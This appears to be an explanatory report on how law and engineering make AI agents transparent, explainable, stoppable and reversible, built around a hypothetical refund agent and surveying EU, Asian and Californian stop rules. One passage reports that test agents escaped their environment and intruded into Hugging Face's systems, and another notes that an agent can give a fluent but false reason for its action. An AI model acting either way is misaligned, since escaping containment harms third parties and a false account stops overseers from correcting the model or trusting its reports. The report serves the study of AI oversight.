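# Guardrails for AI agents: transparency, explainability, interruptibility and reversibility in law and engineering

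## What the four guardrails mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot can tell a customer how to claim a refund, while an agent can look up the order, pay the money and send the confirmation. An agent can therefore make a wrong payment or delete a file by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are usually limited to what it writes.

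Four properties recur in proposals for keeping AI agents under control. Transparency means people can find out that an agent is an AI, who runs it, what it can do and what it did. Explainability means someone can give an accurate and understandable account of why it acted as it did. Interruptibility means someone can halt it promptly while it is working, without causing further harm by doing so. Reversibility means its effects on the world can be undone, wholly or in part. The practical requirements depend on how the agent runs.

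### The agent loop

An ordinary computer program, the agent program (engineers often call it the "harness"), passes information to the model, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes the loop in which the program and the model work together in Codex, the company's coding agent. He considers the same loop central to every AI agent.

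The agent program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

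A hypothetical shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The legal guide *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* gives online retailers with this kind of agent as an example of the businesses that Singapore's guidance addresses. The shop's agent handles 30 requests a minute and makes four tool calls for each: it reads the order, edits the order record, pays the refund through a payment service and emails the customer. It therefore makes 120 tool calls a minute, and nobody looks at them individually.

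The model only produces text, and the agent program acts on it, so the model never touches the shop's money itself. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such program, treats this separation of tool selection from tool execution as the key property of its design, because it lets the program check a permission, ask a person or refuse before anything happens. Agentao also gives every tool call a stable identifier, so someone can later match the permission decision, the tool's output and the record of the run.

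The model usually runs on its provider's server in a data centre, while the agent program runs elsewhere and reaches it over the internet (*Inference after coding agents*, 2026). An agent therefore has no inherent single off switch, and can be halted at the model, the program, the tools or its access rights. Safeguards can also sit in different places. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach) covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. For the shop, a cap on refunds inside the agent program would offer little protection if another route to the payment service had no cap.

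An agent program can record every message, tool call and result that passes through it in a log, also called a trace. The prompt is a poor substitute for this log. When a Codex conversation grows too long for the model, the program replaces the history with a shorter, partly encrypted version. The program also receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary alongside encrypted text. A shop that kept only the current prompt could lose the details of the refund it needs to look into.

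### Who is involved

At least five parties have a stake in the refund agent. The model provider trained the model and runs it. The agent builder, which may be a software firm or the shop's own staff, wrote the agent program. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its work. The user is the fourth party, and anyone else affected by the agent's actions is the fifth. The payment and email services are also parties, since the agent can do nothing without them. EU law uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. Here, that would normally be the agent builder.

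*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. A customer who asks the agent for a refund in a chat window is its user. But if an employee gives the agent return forms to process, the employee is the user and the customer is an affected third party, who may never learn that an agent handled the case.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, describes two obstacles to holding anyone liable. The first is the "many hands" problem, in which so many firms contribute to an agent that an injured person can hardly prove whose act or omission caused the harm. The second is invisibility, since people who do not know they dealt with an agent cannot bring a claim against the firm that ran it.

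Proposals for dividing the responsibility differ. Interface would often hold the upstream developers jointly responsible, so that the injured person does not have to search for the party at fault. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the agent program that coordinates the model and the tools the duty to protect the end user and to resolve any problems involving third parties. In practice, that duty must fall on the people behind the program. The paper leaves the end user with final responsibility for having used the whole chain. Singapore's regulator IMDA, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), places responsibility first on the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent. The framework is guidance for organisations and is still changing. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance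 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a revision on 20 May, four months after the first version.

The practical power to correct a mistake is divided too. The model provider can cut off the model but cannot get a refund back. The payment service may be able to recall a payment but does not know which refunds were wrong. The customer may be the first to notice a mistake but has no access to any of the systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sensibly argues that a customer should not need an employee's agent console to get a record corrected, and proposes that any challenge start from an identifier attached to the action.

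### The refund agent goes wrong

One morning the agent starts applying a wrong rule. When a customer buys two items, for £20 and £60, and returns the cheaper one, the agent refunds the full £80. Refunds on single-item orders are still correct, so the error is easy to miss. After twenty minutes, a customer writes in to ask about the extra money, but the agent has already handled 600 requests. If a third of them involved a similar two-item order, the shop has overpaid 200 people by £60 each, or £12,000 in total, and continues to lose £600 a minute.

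Transparency lets the shop find those 200 people. With a full log, staff can compare each payment with the price of the returned item and list the mismatches. The log does not necessarily reveal the cause, so staff also need explainability. Someone may have changed "refund the item" to "refund the order" in the returns policy that morning. The order database may have started returning the order total in a field that used to hold the item price. Or the model may have had correct information and misapplied it. Each cause calls for a different repair, possibly by a different company, and a shop that guesses wrong will restart the agent with the fault still in it.

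The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which is now under revision. It says transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. The wider definition of explainability given above covers both how and why, which is closer to what a customer or a court would want to know. Transparency and explainability can each exist without the other. A complete log may leave everyone unsure why the agent acted. An agent can also give the customer a fluent reason for the £80 that has nothing to do with the real cause, which is why the definition requires an accurate account.

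Interruptibility lets the shop stop the losses, but an abrupt halt can create new errors. If each request takes twenty seconds, then at 30 a minute about ten are in progress at any moment. Cutting every connection at once would interrupt some requests after the record edit but before the payment, so the shop's books would show refunds that customers never got. A better halt accepts no new requests and either completes the ten in progress or cancels them cleanly. Engineers and lawyers call the result a safe state, in which the halted system causes no further harm and leaves nothing dangerously half done. Which option is safe depends on the fault. Here, completing the ten requests would mean a few more overpayments.

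The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring and credit scoring, to have a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The law professor Oren Perez quotes this provision in *The Law of Stop* (2026) and objects that it leaves open who may stop the system, when, and what a safe state is. He regards stopping as an institutional practice as much as a technical one. The shop example supports this view, because a stop button does little good if the employee who reads the customer's message has no authority to press it, or must first prove a pattern from a single complaint.

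Stopping an agent is also different from withdrawing a product, though people use "kill switch" for both. On 12 June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned on 1 July. That decision was about who may have access to a model. The following month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in progress without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

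A withdrawal can halt agents as a side effect. If the refund agent ran on a withdrawn model, the model would stop responding at whatever step each request had reached, regardless of the state of the shop's books.

### Restoring and compensating

Halting the agent cleanly does not recover any of the 200 overpayments, and neither does resetting it to the minute before the fault began. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's working context from the changes it has made in the world. The context is data, so the agent program can always restore it to an earlier point, but changes in the world can be undone only in part.

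Undoing an action can mean restoring the earlier state or, if nobody can erase the action, compensating for it with a later one that offsets it. Zhai and colleagues give as examples sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

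The edit to the order record can meet all three if the shop kept the previous version and no outsider has relied on the new one. Even then, restoring the previous version could erase a correction that a customer had since made to the delivery address. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with small text files, restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the starting text but erased legitimate later edits.

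The email and the payment fail the third condition because both have reached the customer. The shop can send a correction, and it can ask for the £60 back or, where its terms and the payment service allow, charge the card again. How far that counts as undoing is open to dispute. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, and IMDA puts payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions that a person should approve first. A shop with a working way to reclaim money is better off than one without, but some customers will have spent the money, and some will be annoyed. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete function does not show that all the consequences are limited. *When Agents Act Unwatched* likewise asks designers to describe undo by its consequences, since cancelling a tool call does nothing about data that somebody has already copied.

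So the shop needs more than a way to stop the agent. Without a log, it cannot tell the 200 customers it overpaid from the 400 it paid correctly, and clawing money back from all 600 would wrong those 400. It also needs a way to reclaim the money, because a log only shows who was overpaid. Human approval before each payment would have prevented much of this, but at 30 payments a minute, a single employee would have two seconds to review each one. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

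### What different kinds of evidence can show

A statute or regulation establishes what the law requires and of whom. The EU provision on stop buttons, for example, is evidence of a duty but does not show that any particular agent can reach a safe state. Older rules for railways, factories and financial markets show how regulators and courts have settled comparable questions for machines that did not choose their own next step.

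Zhai and colleagues prove that if an action conflicts with what the user now wants and has no exact inverse, the agent cannot avoid having to compensate for it, however well it plans. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows directly from how they define the classes of action. It does not establish whether a given card refund has an exact inverse, which depends on the payment service.

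Tests show how a mechanism behaves under set conditions. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, edits were made one at a time, so the results do not cover two people writing to a record while a restore is running. Waghmare and Sufi also work for the company whose classification tool they evaluate, though they report its failures openly.

Incident records cover reported events outside the laboratory. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Such a database would seldom include an agent that an employee halted before it hurt anyone, so the figure does not measure how often stop mechanisms fail.

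## Laws that require an AI system to be stoppable

The EU AI Act has more provisions on stopping AI systems than the Asian and American laws discussed below, but it does not define an AI agent. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains why the Commission thinks the Act covers agents anyway. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots). It usually also has an interface, which makes the whole thing an AI system under the Act. The rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models therefore both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

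*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent that edits records and sends emails easily fits it. As a result, two companies can have separate duties for the same agent, the model provider for the model and the agent builder for the agent.

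The AI Act requires a stop button only for high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its job. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that issues refunds, like the shop's, normally faces only the Act's transparency rules, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. Under the Act, the shop could therefore run its refund agent without a stop button, but it would need one for an agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails, because that agent is high-risk.

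Splitting the hiring agent into several smaller agents would not remove its high-risk status. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), treat linked agents as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Having a human approve the results does not remove high-risk status either. The shop could also become a provider, with much heavier duties, even though it is not a software company. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen when a firm creates an agent to sift CVs or uses a general-purpose tool for the same purpose.

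### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that people can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The overseers assigned by the deployer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". An explanatory recital, which Perez quotes, adds that the system should have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

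The power to reverse an output suits a system that makes recommendations. If the hiring agent ranks an applicant fortieth, the overseer can move her to the top. But if the agent has already emailed her a rejection and she has taken another job, correcting the ranking does not make her available again. A court might read "output" broadly enough to include the email, but Article 14 would still be at most a weak reversibility rule, because it does not expressly require the provider to build a way to undo the effects of the agent's tool calls.

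Perez found no AI law or standard, including the EU Act, that defines "safe state". Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward, even though an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to.

The provision gives little detail, but a safe state need not be the state before the agent acted. Suppose the hiring agent halts between two applicants and leaves an exact list of everyone it has emailed. That could reasonably count as safe, even though nobody can unsend the emails. A halt after the agent has rejected half the applicants, but before it has saved their rankings, probably could not. The Act leaves the provider to work out where the agent can halt safely and how it reaches those points.

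Before selling the system, the provider must assess the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for in its technical documentation and explain them to the deployer in its instructions. Perez points out that the only technical measures named in these documentation rules are ones that help people interpret the system's output. A provider could therefore describe its dashboard at length and say little about what happens to pending tool calls when someone presses stop.

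In its guidance, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) distinguishes between having a person approve each action beforehand and having a person review actions afterwards, with the power to reverse them. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends prior approval, even when there are many actions to approve. It does not particularly recommend relying on later review, because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. In either case, it wants a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for restoring the work the system was doing. It also suggests testing whether overseers notice errors deliberately introduced in a test environment.

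The advice is not binding, and it fits some agents much better than others. AESIA concedes that approving every action is often impossible at high volume, so a firm with a fast agent may be unable to follow the recommendation. Its two worked examples, an insulin pump and a system for awarding welfare payments, both propose something to a professional and wait for an answer rather than carrying out a long chain of actions alone. AESIA also does not explain how to reconcile immediate deactivation with a halt in a safe state, although the two can conflict when an agent is in the middle of several tool calls.

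### Who must stop a system already in use

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor, and the national regulator, without undue delay.

Perez calls this trigger self-judging. The deployer decides whether it has reason for concern, the provider writes the instructions, and the Act gives the deployer no independent means of discovering a risk. An employer, for example, would have no duty to suspend its hiring agent until it suspected that the agent was marking down older applicants. Article 20 similarly requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have reason to think breaks the rules, and again the company makes the first judgement.

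National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, can act under Article 79 if they find that an AI system presents a risk. They can order the company responsible to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it by a deadline they set, which can be no later than 15 working days. If the company does not act adequately, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 81, if the Commission upholds a national measure against a non-compliant system, every other member state must restrict that system too. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing technical documents.

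These product-safety powers cover systems already in use as well as sales. In the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching new customers, but recall includes "disabling the use" of one that deployers already have. An authority can therefore order a running agent to be shut down, though Perez is right that it has no power over the Article 14 button itself. Such an order is also likely to be slow. The shop's refund agent lost £12,000 in twenty minutes, while the longest deadline under Article 79 is three working weeks.

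The Commission, which sits above the national regulators, can act against the model itself. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model would also halt every agent that depends on it, including those doing nothing wrong.

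Some model providers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which lists losing the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk. Signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they judge that themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a much milder step than ordering a withdrawal.

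### What applies now

Most of the duties above have not started, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted on 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. The rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Articles 14, 20 and 26(5) apply only from those dates, so an employer that runs a CV-sifting agent in the EU today has no duty under the AI Act to be able to stop it.

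The authorities' powers took effect before some of the duties they enforce. Articles 79 to 83 and Article 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. But Articles 82 and 83 concern high-risk systems, so authorities will have little use for them until the high-risk rules begin to apply. For now, the Commission's power over general-purpose models matters more, because the duties of those models' providers are already in force.

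Technical standards should eventually fill in the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues identify prEN 18229-1 as the draft that covers human oversight, along with logging and transparency. In May 2026 Data Protection Report counted three draft standards out for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. The oversight standard was not among them. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

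The standards may still leave the safe-state question open. Nannini and colleagues expect any standard on Article 14 to address agents that take many steps without approval, but they infer this from the Act's requirements because most of the drafts are confidential. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which predicted that the standards would probably not fully address agent risks. Gardhouse and Oueslati work there too, so their criticism doesn't independently confirm that prediction.

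### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for instance as it builds up memory or adjusts to feedback. The legal difficulty is distinguishing adaptation that the provider planned for from a "substantial modification". The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment of the system, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

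A hiring agent might keep notes on which candidates managers chose to interview and, over six months, begin to favour graduates of two universities. If the provider can trace how the notes changed the rankings, it can correct the fault or argue that it had planned for this kind of learning. Otherwise, it can't show whether the agent is still the system it assessed. The overseer, who under Article 14 must be able to detect anomalies, may not notice the change. The claim seems right for an agent like this.

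It covers fewer agents than it appears to. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", so drift is not unlawful in itself, and the question is whether it is "untraceable". A provider could avoid much of the problem by fixing the model version and logging every change to the agent's memory and instructions. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the postponement became law. No hiring agent can now breach Article 14 before December 2027, so "cannot currently satisfy" is best read as a judgement about the Act's wording.

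Official guidance neither confirms nor rebuts the claim. The European Commission applies the high-risk requirements to agents and does not suggest that any group of agents is bound to fail them. AESIA asks for special care when a new version of the data or the model goes live, and makes the deployer responsible for checking that the system's behaviour in use still conforms to the Act. This works well when changes arrive as releases, but an agent that changes a little every day through its own memory has no release date to prompt the extra check, and AESIA's guide has no separate procedure for this case.

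### Korea, Vietnam, China and California

Outside the EU, five AI laws in Asia and one in California contain binding rules on stopping AI systems. The table is based on Perez, who read the Chinese and Vietnamese texts in unofficial translation.

| Law | Who can require or must carry out the stop | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency can request it; the developer, user or provider must comply unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body | The AI system |
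| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | The science minister can order it | An investigation that finds a breach of the Act | The operator's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers must act; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident | The AI system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a breach | The content or the service |
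| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to stop | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours; public lawyers can sue a licensee that carries on | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content | One licensee's use |

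Korea's Article 60 comes closest to a true emergency stop. A government agency can use it before anyone has been hurt and without first proving a breach. The science minister may publish emergency shutdown as a protective measure and recommend that companies adopt it, but the article does not require them to build it. An agency could therefore issue a valid request to a company that has no clean way to carry it out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not require companies to build a shutdown either, and mentions it only in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

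Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law he examined. Its main limitation is that the duties in Article 12 start only when a serious incident occurs, so they do little for someone who sees one coming. A temporary provision allows earlier action against systems that were already running when the law took effect. These systems have 12 to 18 months to comply, and during that time the authority can request their suspension if it decides that they risk causing serious harm.

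The Chinese rules are mainly about information. A regulator that suspends a chatbot service can stop agents that depend on it, but the 2023 measures start from illegal content and don't address an agent's half-finished work. The 2026 measures, which cover services that imitate human interaction, require a provider that limits or stops a service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what to preserve during a stop.

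California's rule is even narrower. A customer that has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content loses access, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The rule would not help with an agent that labels everything correctly but pays the wrong people. Perez found no AI-specific law in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system, though California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to report serious safety incidents.

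### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found a binding stop requirement only in the EU Act and the six laws in the table. He included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and company safety frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He counted a provision as a stop requirement only if it created a power to order a stop, or a duty to carry one out or make one possible. He did not count provisions for cutting off a single misbehaving user.

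"Seven of forty" makes the law look sparser than it is, because of what Perez included in the total. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company commitments, most of which could not bind anyone. If the chatbot laws count as one entry and those twelve are removed, seven of sixteen have a binding stop rule. The survey also leaves out a Texas law that requires the state to suspend, revoke or restrict an unsafe automated vehicle's authorisation, although this law can plainly be used to stop an AI system.

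Perez's other finding, that only three of the seven rules target a system in operation, is better supported. Those three are the EU Act, Korea's Article 60 and Vietnam's law. The other four stop a service or somebody's use of it. He compares the rules on what can be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts, and he finds gaps in all four areas.

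In the EU, authority to stop an AI system is divided among the overseer, the deployer, the provider and the regulator. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it becomes the provider, and the original provider then generally owes it only information and technical help for complying with the AI Act. The duty to act can thus pass to a company less able to stop the system. No law in force gives anyone power over the servers, chips or electricity that an agent runs on. Such power would matter most if the company running the agent refused to cooperate or had lost control of it.

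Perez argues that nearly all the rules are triggered either by the company's own judgement or by a breach that somebody has already detected. He counts only two exceptions, Korea's rule on imminent harm and Vietnam's temporary power. Article 82 of the EU Act seems to be a third. It applies when a regulator finds that a high-risk system complies with the rules but still presents a risk, so it requires neither a breach nor the company's agreement. His broader point still holds, because the regulator would get most of its information from the company. A rejected job applicant who notices a pattern can complain, but the regulator only has to take her complaint into account.

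The gap most specific to agents is the lack of rules for coordinating a stop. The EU Act sets out who must notify whom, but not who must act first, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. If an employer suspends its hiring agent, rejection emails the agent has already queued with an outside email service could still go out. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs to comply with the Act, but it does not specify what they must do for each other during a stop.

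None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence is needed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn models in stages, after training a filter to block the weakness the government had identified. No stopping law required that sequence. An employer that suspends its hiring agent under Article 26(5) will likewise have to decide for itself when the reason for concern has gone.

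## Laws on transparency and explanation, and how they are enforced

Deployers can suspend a dangerous agent only if they notice the danger, and people can challenge an agent's decision only if they know about it. EU law requires companies to give information to the public, deployers, the people a decision affects, and regulators. Most of the AI Act's information duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. Until then, anyone who wants an agent's decision explained has to rely mainly on data protection law, which dates from 2016.

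### Notice that an agent is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, and to disclose deepfakes. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, so the delay to the high-risk rules did not apply to these rules. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking content. According to the European Commission, Article 50 covers agents that interact with people or generate content.

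A customer who asks the shop's refund agent for a refund in a chat window must therefore be told that she is talking to an AI. Article 50 protects a customer less if an employee passes his return form to the agent. He receives a payment and perhaps an email, and it is debatable whether he has interacted with an AI system at all. Even the customer in the chat window is entitled under Article 50 to know only that the agent is an AI, not who built it, what it can do or what it did with her order.

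Article 26(11) goes further for AI systems put to the high-risk uses that the Act lists. From December 2027, a deployer that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so, even if they never exchanged a message with it. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

### What the deployer receives

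Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and any changes the provider planned in advance. They must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A provider might argue that its agent has no such abilities, but it would still have to meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output.

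*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) compares the explanation duties in EU and UK law and finds it unclear exactly what a provider must hand over. It also warns that major vendors may refuse to give more detail than they already publish. A bank that builds a lending agent on such a vendor's model would then have to decide whether it knows enough to use the agent lawfully.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor the system in use. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person affected. In the text set out by Osborne Clarke, Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each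 use and the people who verified a match. The provider of a lending agent must therefore work out for itself whether to record every document the agent read and every tool call it made.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. The condition "under their control" seriously limits this duty for agents, because several companies may hold parts of the record. A bank might have its agent's tool calls but lack an outside scoring service's working data and the model's full reasoning, which the model provider may encrypt. The Act does not require the bank to obtain logs it never controlled.

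A bank can also become responsible for an agent without being entitled to its documentation. If the bank turns a general office agent into a credit assessor, it takes over the provider's duties. The original provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its product was not to become a high-risk system. The bank's best remaining option would then be the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between providers and their suppliers.

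### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, present their side and contest the decision.

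Articles 13 and 14 require a company that makes such decisions to tell people so when it obtains their data, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later.

Adding an employee to the process does not necessarily avoid these duties. Evans and colleagues explain that regulators expect the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Someone who approves whatever the agent proposes does not meet this standard. The UK has since lifted the ban, except for the most sensitive categories of data, but has kept the right to an explanation.

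Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right, which differs from the GDPR's in several ways.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides how to use the personal data | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice |
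| Who can ask | Individuals | Individuals and organisations |
| What they can learn | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to compensation | Yes | None in the AI Act |

The second row is likely to make the most difference for agents. If a loan officer properly studies each of an agent's recommendations and rejects some of them, the bank's decisions probably fall outside the GDPR's ban. They would still fall under Article 86, because the officer relies on the agent's output.

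That right will have little practical use before December 2027, because Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk and the Omnibus postponed the classification rules. Many agents may remain exempt after that. The Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use on the starting date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have some reason to launch lending agents before that date and change them as little as possible.

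### What counts as meaningful information

Two rulings on credit scores by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely determine what a company must explain. In one of them, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It called the factors and their weights a trade secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

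The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, only the bank would have owed an explanation, and it generally would not have known how the agency produced the score.

Agents often divide work in the same way. One company's agent might rate applicants, and a bank's agent might use the rating to approve or refuse them. Under the Court's reasoning, the first company would probably have to explain its rating if the bank's agent nearly always followed it. Such reliance is harder to prove for an agent than for a bank with a fixed cut-off score. If the agent reads the rating alongside bank statements and an applicant's own account of her finances, there is no written rule for how much weight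 the rating carries. The bank could estimate that weight by comparing many outcomes, but an individual applicant could not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

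A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and it cannot be withheld because the system is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different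 data would have changed the result.

An agent's complete log of, say, two hundred tool calls would therefore fail as an explanation, because the Court rejected that kind of step-by-step description. A useful answer might be that the bank requires applicants to have €400 left each month after regular bills, and that the agent calculated that this applicant had less. The bank would still need the log to check whether this was true. Whether a model can accurately report its own reasons is a technical question, but a plausible reason invented afterwards would not describe the procedure actually applied.

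The ruling is weaker on verification. CK can insist on seeing the personal data used and the credit profile that led to the refusal, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why that profile differed from the result it sent her. But the Court gave her no general right to the material she would need to test the explanation herself, so a regulator or court will usually have to detect an explanation that is clear but false.

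### Trade secrets

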